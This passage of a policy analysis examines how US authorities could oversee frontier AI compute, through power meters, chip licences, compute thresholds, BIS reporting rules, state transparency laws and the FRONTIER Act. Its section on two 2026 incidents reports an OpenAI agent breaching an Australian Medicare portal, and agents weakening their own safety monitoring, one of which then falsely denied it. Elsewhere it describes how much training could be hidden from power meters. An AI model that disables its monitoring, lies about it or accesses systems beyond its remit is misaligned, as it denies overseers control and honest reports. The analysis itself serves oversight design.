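Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would also be a big job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether one meter for the whole building could detect training instead. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Their method follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the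 recordings without such a run. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real facility.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would produce nearly three false alarms a day at a site doing only inference, since a day has 288 such periods. Fifty such sites would produce 144 a day. Kimpson and colleagues also combined a whole day's readings into one test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, fifty such sites would produce one false alarm every 20 days, which inspectors could handle.

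These teams also tested cases in which operators tried to disguise training. The disguises usually slowed the training or required extra computing, but some substantially reduced detection.

A more basic difficulty for domestic oversight is that these tests were designed for agreements that forbid or limit training, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models openly and almost constantly. An overseer would learn nothing new from an alarm showing that a large OpenAI cluster was training, and would want to know when a particular run began, how large it was and what the model was learning. A building's meter might show when the run began, but not its size or what the model was learning. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that the meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so large batches of inference could trigger the alarm too.

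The tests also focus on ordinary training and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating many answers, which is inference, and updating the weights, so its power pattern may differ.

An overseer could learn more from the data traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues describe "network taps", devices that copy this traffic so it can be compared with the declared work. Engineers still have to design suitable taps and the software to interpret the data. Scher and Thiergart have a simpler idea that existing technology can support. If a group of chips has only a slow connection to the outside, it can run models for customers but cannot take part in a large training run. An inspector could confirm from the cabling that the connection is slow. This approach would suit sites licensed only for inference, but not the sites where frontier developers train their models.

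### What a meter can say about quantity

An overseer might hope to use a power meter to count operations, since each one uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how well this can succeed. The energy a meter records has three parts:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for undeclared work + overhead

The overseer sees only the total. The energy for one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, so the same declared work can honestly use a range of amounts. Overhead such as cooling varies too. The overseer has to accept any total that honest work could explain, which leaves room for

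undeclared operations ≤ (range for declared work + range for overhead) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation

Undeclared work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's older A100 chips and expressed them as a share of the machine's capacity. The last column below applies their figures to the example cluster, which could do at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. These numbers are only illustrative because an H100 would have somewhat different ranges.

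| Case | Share of capacity | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Most that the meter might miss | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| Amount shown to be possible to miss | 0.41 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Most that it might miss with re-runs and other strict conditions | 0.059 | 0.46 × 10^26 |

The first share is above 1 because a chip can do more operations in a shorter number format than in the declared one. With the meter alone, an overseer could miss a run as large as the whole example. If the overseer can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the largest run it could miss falls to less than half of 10^26 operations. A meter is therefore much more useful when combined with spot checks than when it replaces them.

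### Chips that need a renewable licence

A government could also require chips to obtain permission to keep working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as passing data in the right direction, and has an allowance of operations that starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. To increase the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and works until the allowance runs out. An old licence cannot be reused because each request contains a new number.

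The design would take up little space on the chip. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

A chip's licence to run has to expire because the owner could block any signal telling the chip to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable form of remote off-switch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would allow a chip whose licence has expired either to shut down completely or to continue at reduced capacity.

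A licence limits how much work a chip can do but does not show what the work is. If the authority has issued a company licences for 10^25 operations, the company's chips cannot have done more. The licences would give a better count of operations than a power meter. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that a device could require a licence only for certain actions, such as a very large training run, and that the authority could grant it once the developer had passed an audit. The authority could then suspend a run, which it cannot do with a data-centre licence, but the chip would need some way to detect the run.

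These mechanisms are still only proposals. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them fully, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use. If the companies started now, enough chips would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie has also proposed a version that uses the security hardware in existing chips. It could be ready sooner but would be easier to defeat by physical tampering.

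Any version would also create a new danger for the companies that depended on it. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would stop working permanently, and someone who stole the keys could authorise unlimited use. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the keys.

### How far the technology has got

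More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress written after that request, in August, lists four kinds of verification technology: meters in data centres, mechanisms in chips, spot checks, and "AI inspectors". An AI inspector is a trusted AI system that would examine a company's confidential records, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped.

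The institute judges that none of these is mature and estimates that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. It warns that without better tools, any attempt to pace development might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

Its main remedy is an AI Verification Consortium, or AIVEC, which CAISI would lead together with industry. The consortium would decide what it needs to verify and by when, and give grants to technical teams. It would also provide them with hardware, because one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The Institute for Progress also proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had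 broken one. Later, the consortium would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

A contest of that kind would address the main gap in the evidence, which is that the power tests used only single chips, small groups of chips or simulations. The institute also recommends that BIS build a chip registry from sellers' records to support verification. The registry would give the consortium's tools a list of chips to check.

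Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for developing hardware mechanisms that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". But they were considering rival states, which could take chips apart in secret. An American company would risk prosecution if inspectors found a broken seal, so a domestic system could probably start with less tamper-resistant hardware.

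Some methods need no new technology. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six approaches, and regard both as relatively simple. How well they work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A frontier training run involves many engineers, which improves the odds of detecting a violation.

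### Computing power as a sign of danger

Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether a large number means a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues say that verifying a limit on operations is a separate task from showing that the limit addresses the risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter because it rises with a model's capabilities, outsiders can check it, and developers can calculate it before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities. They would use a compute threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then inform what the developer has to do.

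Sara Hooker disagrees in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She expects fixed thresholds to fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Small models regularly outperform larger, older ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If governments use thresholds anyway, she wants them to adjust the thresholds as the technology changes and to use other measures of risk as well.

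Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect measure, but they disagree about how many dangerous models will fall below the compute threshold. Changes in how developers build and use models have strengthened Hooker's case against fixed thresholds.

Reinforcement learning after the main training run has grown, and the Institute for Progress describes it as a compute-intensive part of building American frontier models. A threshold that counted only the main run would miss this compute. To include it, regulators would have to decide whether generating millions of practice answers counts as training.

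Developers can also make a finished model more capable, without adding to its training compute, by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together. Li found for Epoch AI that the capacity to run agents has been growing faster than raw computing power, so training compute probably understates what models can do by a growing margin.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, transfers abilities using little computing power. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese companies use it to extract capabilities from American models with very little computing power of their own, and an American industry estimate suggests that stopping them would add about seven months to the US lead. The institute notes that a student much smaller than its teacher benefits less. Within the United States, distillation is less of a problem for oversight when a company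 distils its own large model, because the overseer should already know about the teacher, but a start-up that distils someone else's model might never appear in the records.

Finally, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, in two years. Meanwhile, as the largest computing sites grow, they can reach a fixed threshold faster. At its planned size, the New Mexico site could pass 10^26 operations in about 14 hours at 40% utilisation. A fixed threshold could then produce reports for many minor experiments at the largest companies while missing capable models elsewhere.

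Heim and Koessler's more modest use of thresholds is still sound despite these objections. Like an identity check, a threshold is useful mainly for spotting newcomers. For the leading developers, an overseer would learn more by tracking each company's total computing power and how it is divided between training, research and serving customers. That total would include reinforcement learning and heavy computation at run time, which a count of one training run can leave out. The company would have to supply the breakdown, and the overseer could check parts of it with the methods above.

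### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

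An American overseer would have learned from identity checks that OpenAI was using a large number of chips, as it does every day, and from location checks that they were at the right address. A power meter would presumably have shown ordinary inference, and a renewable licence would have been valid. The agent probably used a tiny fraction of OpenAI's computing power, so no threshold would have singled it out. If the agent ran on rented machines, the cloud provider's network records might have shown a connection to an Australian government address. But OpenAI's agents must make an enormous number of connections, and the provider would have had no particular reason to look at that one.

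The useful evidence would have been OpenAI's log of what the agent did. An overseer could have had it in June if OpenAI had been required to report the breach promptly. The Institute for Progress mentions a similar case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. It argues that companies could test such models more safely inside a highly secure cluster. A data-centre licence might have helped in that case, because an inspector can check whether a test cluster is connected to the outside.

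The other incident took place inside OpenAI, which on 20 October 2026 described two recent cases of agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

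Customer records, locations and training totals would again have looked normal. Attestation is the one tool that might have caught the change. If OpenAI had registered the correct version of its monitoring software, and the machines running it had to confirm regularly that this version was still active, an altered or missing monitor would have triggered an alert within minutes. This would be easier than attesting a whole training run, since the monitor is a smaller program that should change less often. If the agents had instead changed a setting or a list of what to monitor, the attestation would have to cover that as well. Someone at OpenAI would also have to tell the overseer which changes were legitimate.

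## Reporting duties placed directly on AI developers

In both OpenAI incidents, the useful evidence was in the company's own records. The most direct way for an overseer to get such records is to require developers to report. BIS proposed a reporting rule in 2024 that covered American companies' computing at home and at their foreign branches, but never finalized it. Since then, California has enacted reporting duties, and members of Congress have introduced a bill under which developers would send confidential reports to the Commerce Department.

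### The rule BIS proposed in 2024

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who had or acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

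BIS began in January 2024 with a compulsory survey of the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a standing duty in the Federal Register (2024). An American company would have to notify BIS if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- running a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

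The duty covered a company's foreign branches, so a company could not avoid reporting by training at a branch in Malaysia. The rule apparently did not cover a subsidiary incorporated there.

At 10^15 operations per second each, the 100,000 H100s in the example cluster reach exactly the 10^20 threshold. BIS excluded the higher speeds that chips reach on sparse data, but it did not specify a bit length. An owner who counted at 8 bits, where an H100 is twice as fast, would have to report at about 50,000 chips. BIS could have avoided the ambiguity by using its own unit, TPP, in which an H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

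The two triggers complement each other. A cluster of 32,000 H100s is too small to report, but a user who performs 10^26 operations on it in 90 days has to report the run. At a site like the one in New Mexico, Oracle would presumably report the cluster and OpenAI the training. BIS would then have reports from two companies on the same machines, which neither the cloud proposal nor the Diffusion Rule would have provided. Google would have had to report both its clusters and its runs, even though it doesn't rent computing power from anyone.

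Companies would send their notices by 15 January, April, July and October each year. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from interference
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done in response
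- other matters of safety, reliability or national security.

The Federal Register notice gives examples of the red-team results BIS wanted, including results on whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help a terrorist group obtain biological weapons.

A quarterly schedule is slow for this purpose. A developer that decided on a 90-day run just after the April deadline could finish it around the time of its July notice, and would not have to answer questions until August. Under the cloud proposal, a provider had only 15 days to report a foreign customer's run. BIS could have fixed this by requiring a notice before each run, which would have meant little extra work for the companies. BIS expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

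The rule would have given BIS information but no power to stop a run.

### A law about industrial production

BIS could not base this rule on its export-control powers, because a company that trains a model in Texas may export nothing. It used the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct and support industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to demand information from "any person", including for studies of whether American industry can meet defence needs. The president has delegated this power to Commerce, and BIS already uses it to survey the industrial base, whether or not exports or foreign parties are involved.

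BIS argued that makers of military equipment were already building AI models into their products and would come to depend on the most capable ones. It said the government therefore needed to know who was developing such models and whether the models were reliable and secure, and had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use them.

Conservative groups and some Republican politicians objected that the administration had stretched a law about industrial production into a system of AI regulation. The usual practice under that law gives their objection some support. According to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*, industrial-base assessments are meant to draw attention to possible declines in domestic manufacturing. Most BIS surveys cover subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances and production. A permanent duty to report quarterly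 on red-team tests goes well beyond that.

On the other hand, the Act is broadly worded and leaves much to the president's discretion, and its definition of national defence includes homeland security. No court settled the question. The count of clusters and planned training runs seems easiest to defend, because it measures industrial capacity. The questions about dangerous capabilities would be easier to challenge.

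AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued a final version.

The DPA itself may also have lapsed. Most of it is temporary, including the survey power, which is not among the few permanent sections listed in Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. In April a House committee voted 41–0 to extend it further, to 2031, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

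Unless Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA), its survey power ended on 30 September. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported awards of DPA money in late October, but those awards do not show that the survey power is still in force. If it is, a president could revive the 2024 rule by issuing a new order, without a new AI law. Enforcement would be weak because the Act's maximum penalty for wilfully refusing to answer is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

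### State laws

As of December 2026, the binding duties on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

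All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, groups all three as transparency laws. Anthropic supported them.

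A developer can comply with a transparency law by publishing a weak framework and following it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, because lawmakers were starting to rely on these frameworks without knowing how much each one committed the company to do.

California also defines incidents narrowly, counting loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it to California, although SB 53 had been in force for five months. The law also does not require developers to give notice before a training run or to report how much computing power the run used.

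### Federal measures without compulsion

Congress has not yet placed comparable duties on frontier developers. In August, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

In 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI, which Amodei welcomed as an incremental step towards a larger government role. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it can bind companies only through a power Congress has already granted. Amodei described mandatory testing as something still to be added, which suggests that the order did not require it.

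CAISI has tested frontier models since 2024 under voluntary agreements, at first with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its tests can measure things that no chip register records, such as how well a model finds software flaws. But a developer can decline to take part, or offer a model only when it is nearly ready for release. The White House has also published an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord advocates steps similar to placing independent evaluators inside companies. These steps are not legally required either.

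### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

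The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers of duties. Each company also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a framework; have a yearly outside audit; register with Commerce; send confidential risk summaries |
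| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports to Commerce at least every six months |

Developers would normally submit the confidential summaries every quarter, covering catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Internal use matters because a company may use a new model for months before the public sees it, including to build the next model.

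A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports. BIS has its own under secretary in the same department, so Commerce could compare developers' reports with what BIS knew about their chips. Staff would need clear permission to do so, because the bill limits access to people with a specific need to know.

To address the problem of weak frameworks, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, and the verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had kept its promises. These organisations would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff.

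The definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than California's. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Medicare breach. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report the agents that weakened its monitoring. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI thought its agents' behaviour might be benign, so it could have concluded that it had nothing to report.

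The bill omits important information for overseeing computing power. A developer registering with Commerce would report its names, office addresses, owners and contacts, but not its clusters. The public report on a new model would cover matters such as its release date, intended uses and risk assessments, but not the number of operations used to train it. Developers also would not have to announce training runs in advance. The 2024 BIS rule would have covered all three omissions.

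A laboratory with no product could also avoid most of the duties. If it had spent $3 billion but had less than $50 million in revenue, it would not count as large, so it would need no framework, audit or registration. It would not have to publish a model report either, because it had released nothing, which would leave only the duty to report incidents.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days, half the length of the example training run. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million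 per day.

These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill passed in this form, BIS could probably still collect data on chips, but it could not use a data-centre licence to halt a run on those grounds.

The bill would also override state rules on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in the three state laws. An online critique, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, notes that the bill has no whistleblower protections, although its confidential channel would accept reports from the public. The omission is serious because an engineer who worked on a training run is one of the few people who could tell Commerce that the company's account of it was false.

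Other bills address some of the same issues. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require developers to report any internal model that could substantially speed up or automate AI research, according to Fist and Khan's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists a bill by Senator Mark Warner for testing models before release, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to shut those systems down.

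### Amodei's outline

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block the release of any that failed.

On 30 November he went further with an outline for legislation. The government could also block training and internal use, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports the main elements:

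- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, with disclosure of serious incidents
- compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license
- evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees
- a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI
- rules to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

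The speed limit could be a waiting period. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the plan, under which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the period. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Amodei's proposal would leave states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal rules should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

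None of this is law. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has adopted a 14-day waiting period, but it could abandon both.

Export-control tools would help enforce some parts of such a law more than others. If every risk assessment gave the date training began, an overseer could compare that date with cloud bills or power readings. But the overseer could not tell from those sources whether researchers were breaking the waiting period, because a new model helping to design its successor uses the same chips as one answering customers. An embedded evaluator who could read the company's internal logs might detect a violation within days.

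### Regulating the company instead of the model

California's law and the FRONTIER Act both start from the number of operations used to train a single model. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for starting from the company instead. Their proposed law would apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount, and it would cover the company's activities as a whole. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Governments already regulate banks and insurers this way because those firms' products change too fast for rules about each one.

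Their case against model thresholds includes the example of o1-mini, as well as the general doubt about whether computing power tracks danger. OpenAI released this small model in September 2024. It was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models of the time, but it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

Regulators would also have to decide which computation counts toward the reporting threshold. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved point, and it is unclear whether the lost work should count. The same question applies when developers use models to generate training data, and may one day apply to models that keep learning while customers use them. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose the answers that kept them just below the threshold.

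The FRONTIER Act resolves part of this by adding fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, but its definition does not mention failed runs or generated data. Its compute threshold can only go up, because the Under Secretary has no power to lower it, even if smaller models become dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as the theft of algorithmic secrets or an insider's sabotage of safety systems. OpenAI's monitoring failures in October fit this argument well, because they concerned how the company ran its agents and were unrelated to the size of a training run.

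A spending threshold would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. It would also depend on how developers classify their costs. The FRONTIER Act's spending test includes training and evaluation but does not mention the cost of serving customers, so a developer close to the limit would want to attribute as many chip-hours as possible to serving customers.

Even so, a company threshold is the better way to find the leading developers. Their spending is hard to hide from investors and suppliers, and it does not depend on how they divide their work into models. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both a spending test and a compute test, so one that spent $20 billion but kept each model just under 10^26 operations would have no duties under the Act. If Congress let either test suffice, it would close that gap and also cover the laboratory with no revenue.

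### Reports and chip data compared

The table compares direct reporting with the records that chip sellers, data centres and cloud providers could supply if Congress applied the export-control tools domestically.

| Question | Developers' own reports | Chip and cloud data |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the computing power? | The developer names itself and its owners | Buyers and tenants, including developers that never registered |
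| Where is it? | Cluster locations under the 2024 BIS rule; only offices under the FRONTIER Act | Site addresses, which inspectors can check |
| How much is there? | A declared total | Numbers of chips and chip-hours, which set an upper limit |
| What is it used for? | Training plans, test results, internal use and incidents | Little without power readings, re-runs or similar checks |
| Who can act? | The Commerce Secretary, under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | BIS can refuse exports but has no equivalent licence at home |

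Developers' reports are a much better source of information on use and risk than export-control tools for chips, but they depend on the developer being honest. Audits, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers all help keep developers honest, though audits cover only companies that have already come forward.

A developer might not register at all. The FRONTIER Act's specific penalty for operating without registration is $10,000 a day, or $900,000 for a 90-day run, while the example run would cost $432 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The penalty is too small to deter a developer that expects to escape notice.

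Chip and cloud data would make developers less likely to escape the reporting duties. If a company founded last year rented 32,000 H100s, its cloud provider's report would show the rental even if the company had not registered. Commerce would publish a list of registered developers, so officials could look for large customers missing from it. Many of these customers would only be running finished models, but writing to each one would be an easy first step.

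### If a developer declared half

Suppose the developer in the running example does report, but understates the run by half. It used 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation and performed about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, but it declares 1.6 × 10^26. The declared total is still above the threshold, so nothing about the report looks odd by itself.

To report the lower total, the developer has to understate the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation or how long they ran, or claim that some of the work was not training. Some of these false claims would be easier for an overseer to catch than others.

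| False claim | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| 50,000 chips instead of 100,000 | A chip register or the cloud bill |
| 45 days instead of 90 | The cloud bill, or a power meter showing that training continued |
| 20% utilisation instead of 40% | The developer's logs, or re-running part of the work |
| Half the chip-hours went to serving customers | Power readings, network traffic or customer records |

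The bill for the whole run shows 216 million chip-hours. If the developer claims it used 50,000 chips for 90 days, that accounts for only 108 million, and the overseer can ask about the rest.

The claim about utilisation is harder to disprove. The same bill is consistent with 1.6 × 10^26 operations at 20% utilisation, which is poor but possible for a company having technical trouble. A power meter would probably not settle the matter, because the figures for older chips given earlier imply that a company could hide 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a cluster of this size from a meter alone, twice the amount missing here. If the overseer also re-ran samples of the declared work under strict conditions, at most 0.46 × 10^26 operations could stay hidden, so the overseer would detect the false report.

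Chip data would limit how much the developer could understate its training compute. To declare less than 10^26 operations and avoid reporting, it would have to claim a utilisation under 13%. Few investors would accept that from a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, and an overseer should not accept it without seeing the logs.

This check works best on a developer that rents its chips, because the provider keeps a separate record of the chip-hours. If a developer bought its chips from Nvidia, Nvidia's sales records would show how many it bought, but only the developer's own logs would show how long it used them. If Google trained a model on its own chips, both figures would come from Google, and the overseer would need inspectors or embedded evaluators to check either one.

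## Whether export-control statutes reach domestic computing

Officials can check a developer's report against chip and cloud records only if they have the legal power to demand those records. BIS gets most of its power over chips from ECRA, and it based the 2024 cloud proposal on IEEPA. Congress wrote both statutes to deal with foreign countries and foreign people. How much of either applies when an American company buys chips at home and trains a model on them in Texas depends on the statute's wording.

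### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

ECRA requires the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, the same three actions that the November rule covers. In the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, an export includes shipping an item out of the United States, and a reexport includes shipping an item between foreign countries. Both terms also include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person. The chapter defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country".

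Suppose TSMC makes a batch of H100s in Taiwan for Nvidia, and the chips end up in a data centre in Texas. None of the steps in the table fits the definitions.

| Step | Why it is not covered |
|---|---|
| TSMC ships the chips from Taiwan to Texas | A reexport has to end in another foreign country |
| Nvidia sells them to Oracle | The chips stay in the United States |
| Oracle rents them to OpenAI | The end user changes, but not in a foreign country |
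| OpenAI switches them from answering questions to training | The end use changes, but not in a foreign country |

A court would probably expect an export to involve another country or a foreign person, even if a government lawyer argued that the word "includes" leaves the definition of an export open for Commerce to add to. Congress also put the word "foreign" into the definition of an in-country transfer, which suggests that it did not mean to cover domestic transfers.

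The EAR have little practical effect on an AI chip that never leaves Texas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes "all items in the United States" subject to the regulations, including every AI chip in Texas, but the owner of an item needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one. Those parts deal with exports, reexports, transfers abroad and a short list of activities.

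### The power to ask for records

BIS has broader authority to collect information than to require licences. The U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* section lets Commerce require information from American companies when it is "necessary to carry out" the export-control law. The Code's *Enforcement* section also lets officials inspect the records of anyone subject to that law and issue subpoenas.

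Domestic sales are relevant to smuggling because a buyer in the United States can later send a chip abroad illegally. BIS therefore has a reasonable argument that it needs to know who buys AI chips in the United States, and the January 2026 policy on sales to China already requires sellers to add up their American sales. The same argument might support a register of domestic chips and some checks on their location, but not questions about training, because BIS can find out whether a chip has left the country without knowing what it computes.

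Commerce also has a catch-all power to take "any other action" needed to carry out the law, but the same limit applies. ECRA's statement of policy allows officials to use their authority only to further the objectives Congress listed. These include denying useful items to foreign militaries, preserving American military superiority and keeping the country's lead in technology, but not making sure that an American company's model is safe for Americans.

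If BIS built a register to catch smugglers, it could share entries case by case with other agencies, including those that do not enforce export controls. CAISI could presumably see some of the data this way. This is probably the most a domestic overseer could get from ECRA as it stands, and a company could still object that officials were using smuggling as a pretext.

### Deemed exports and foreign staff

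When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export". For example, an engineer in San Francisco who explains a controlled chip design to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa has made a deemed export to Brazil.

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule exempts American citizens, green-card holders and protected people such as refugees, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

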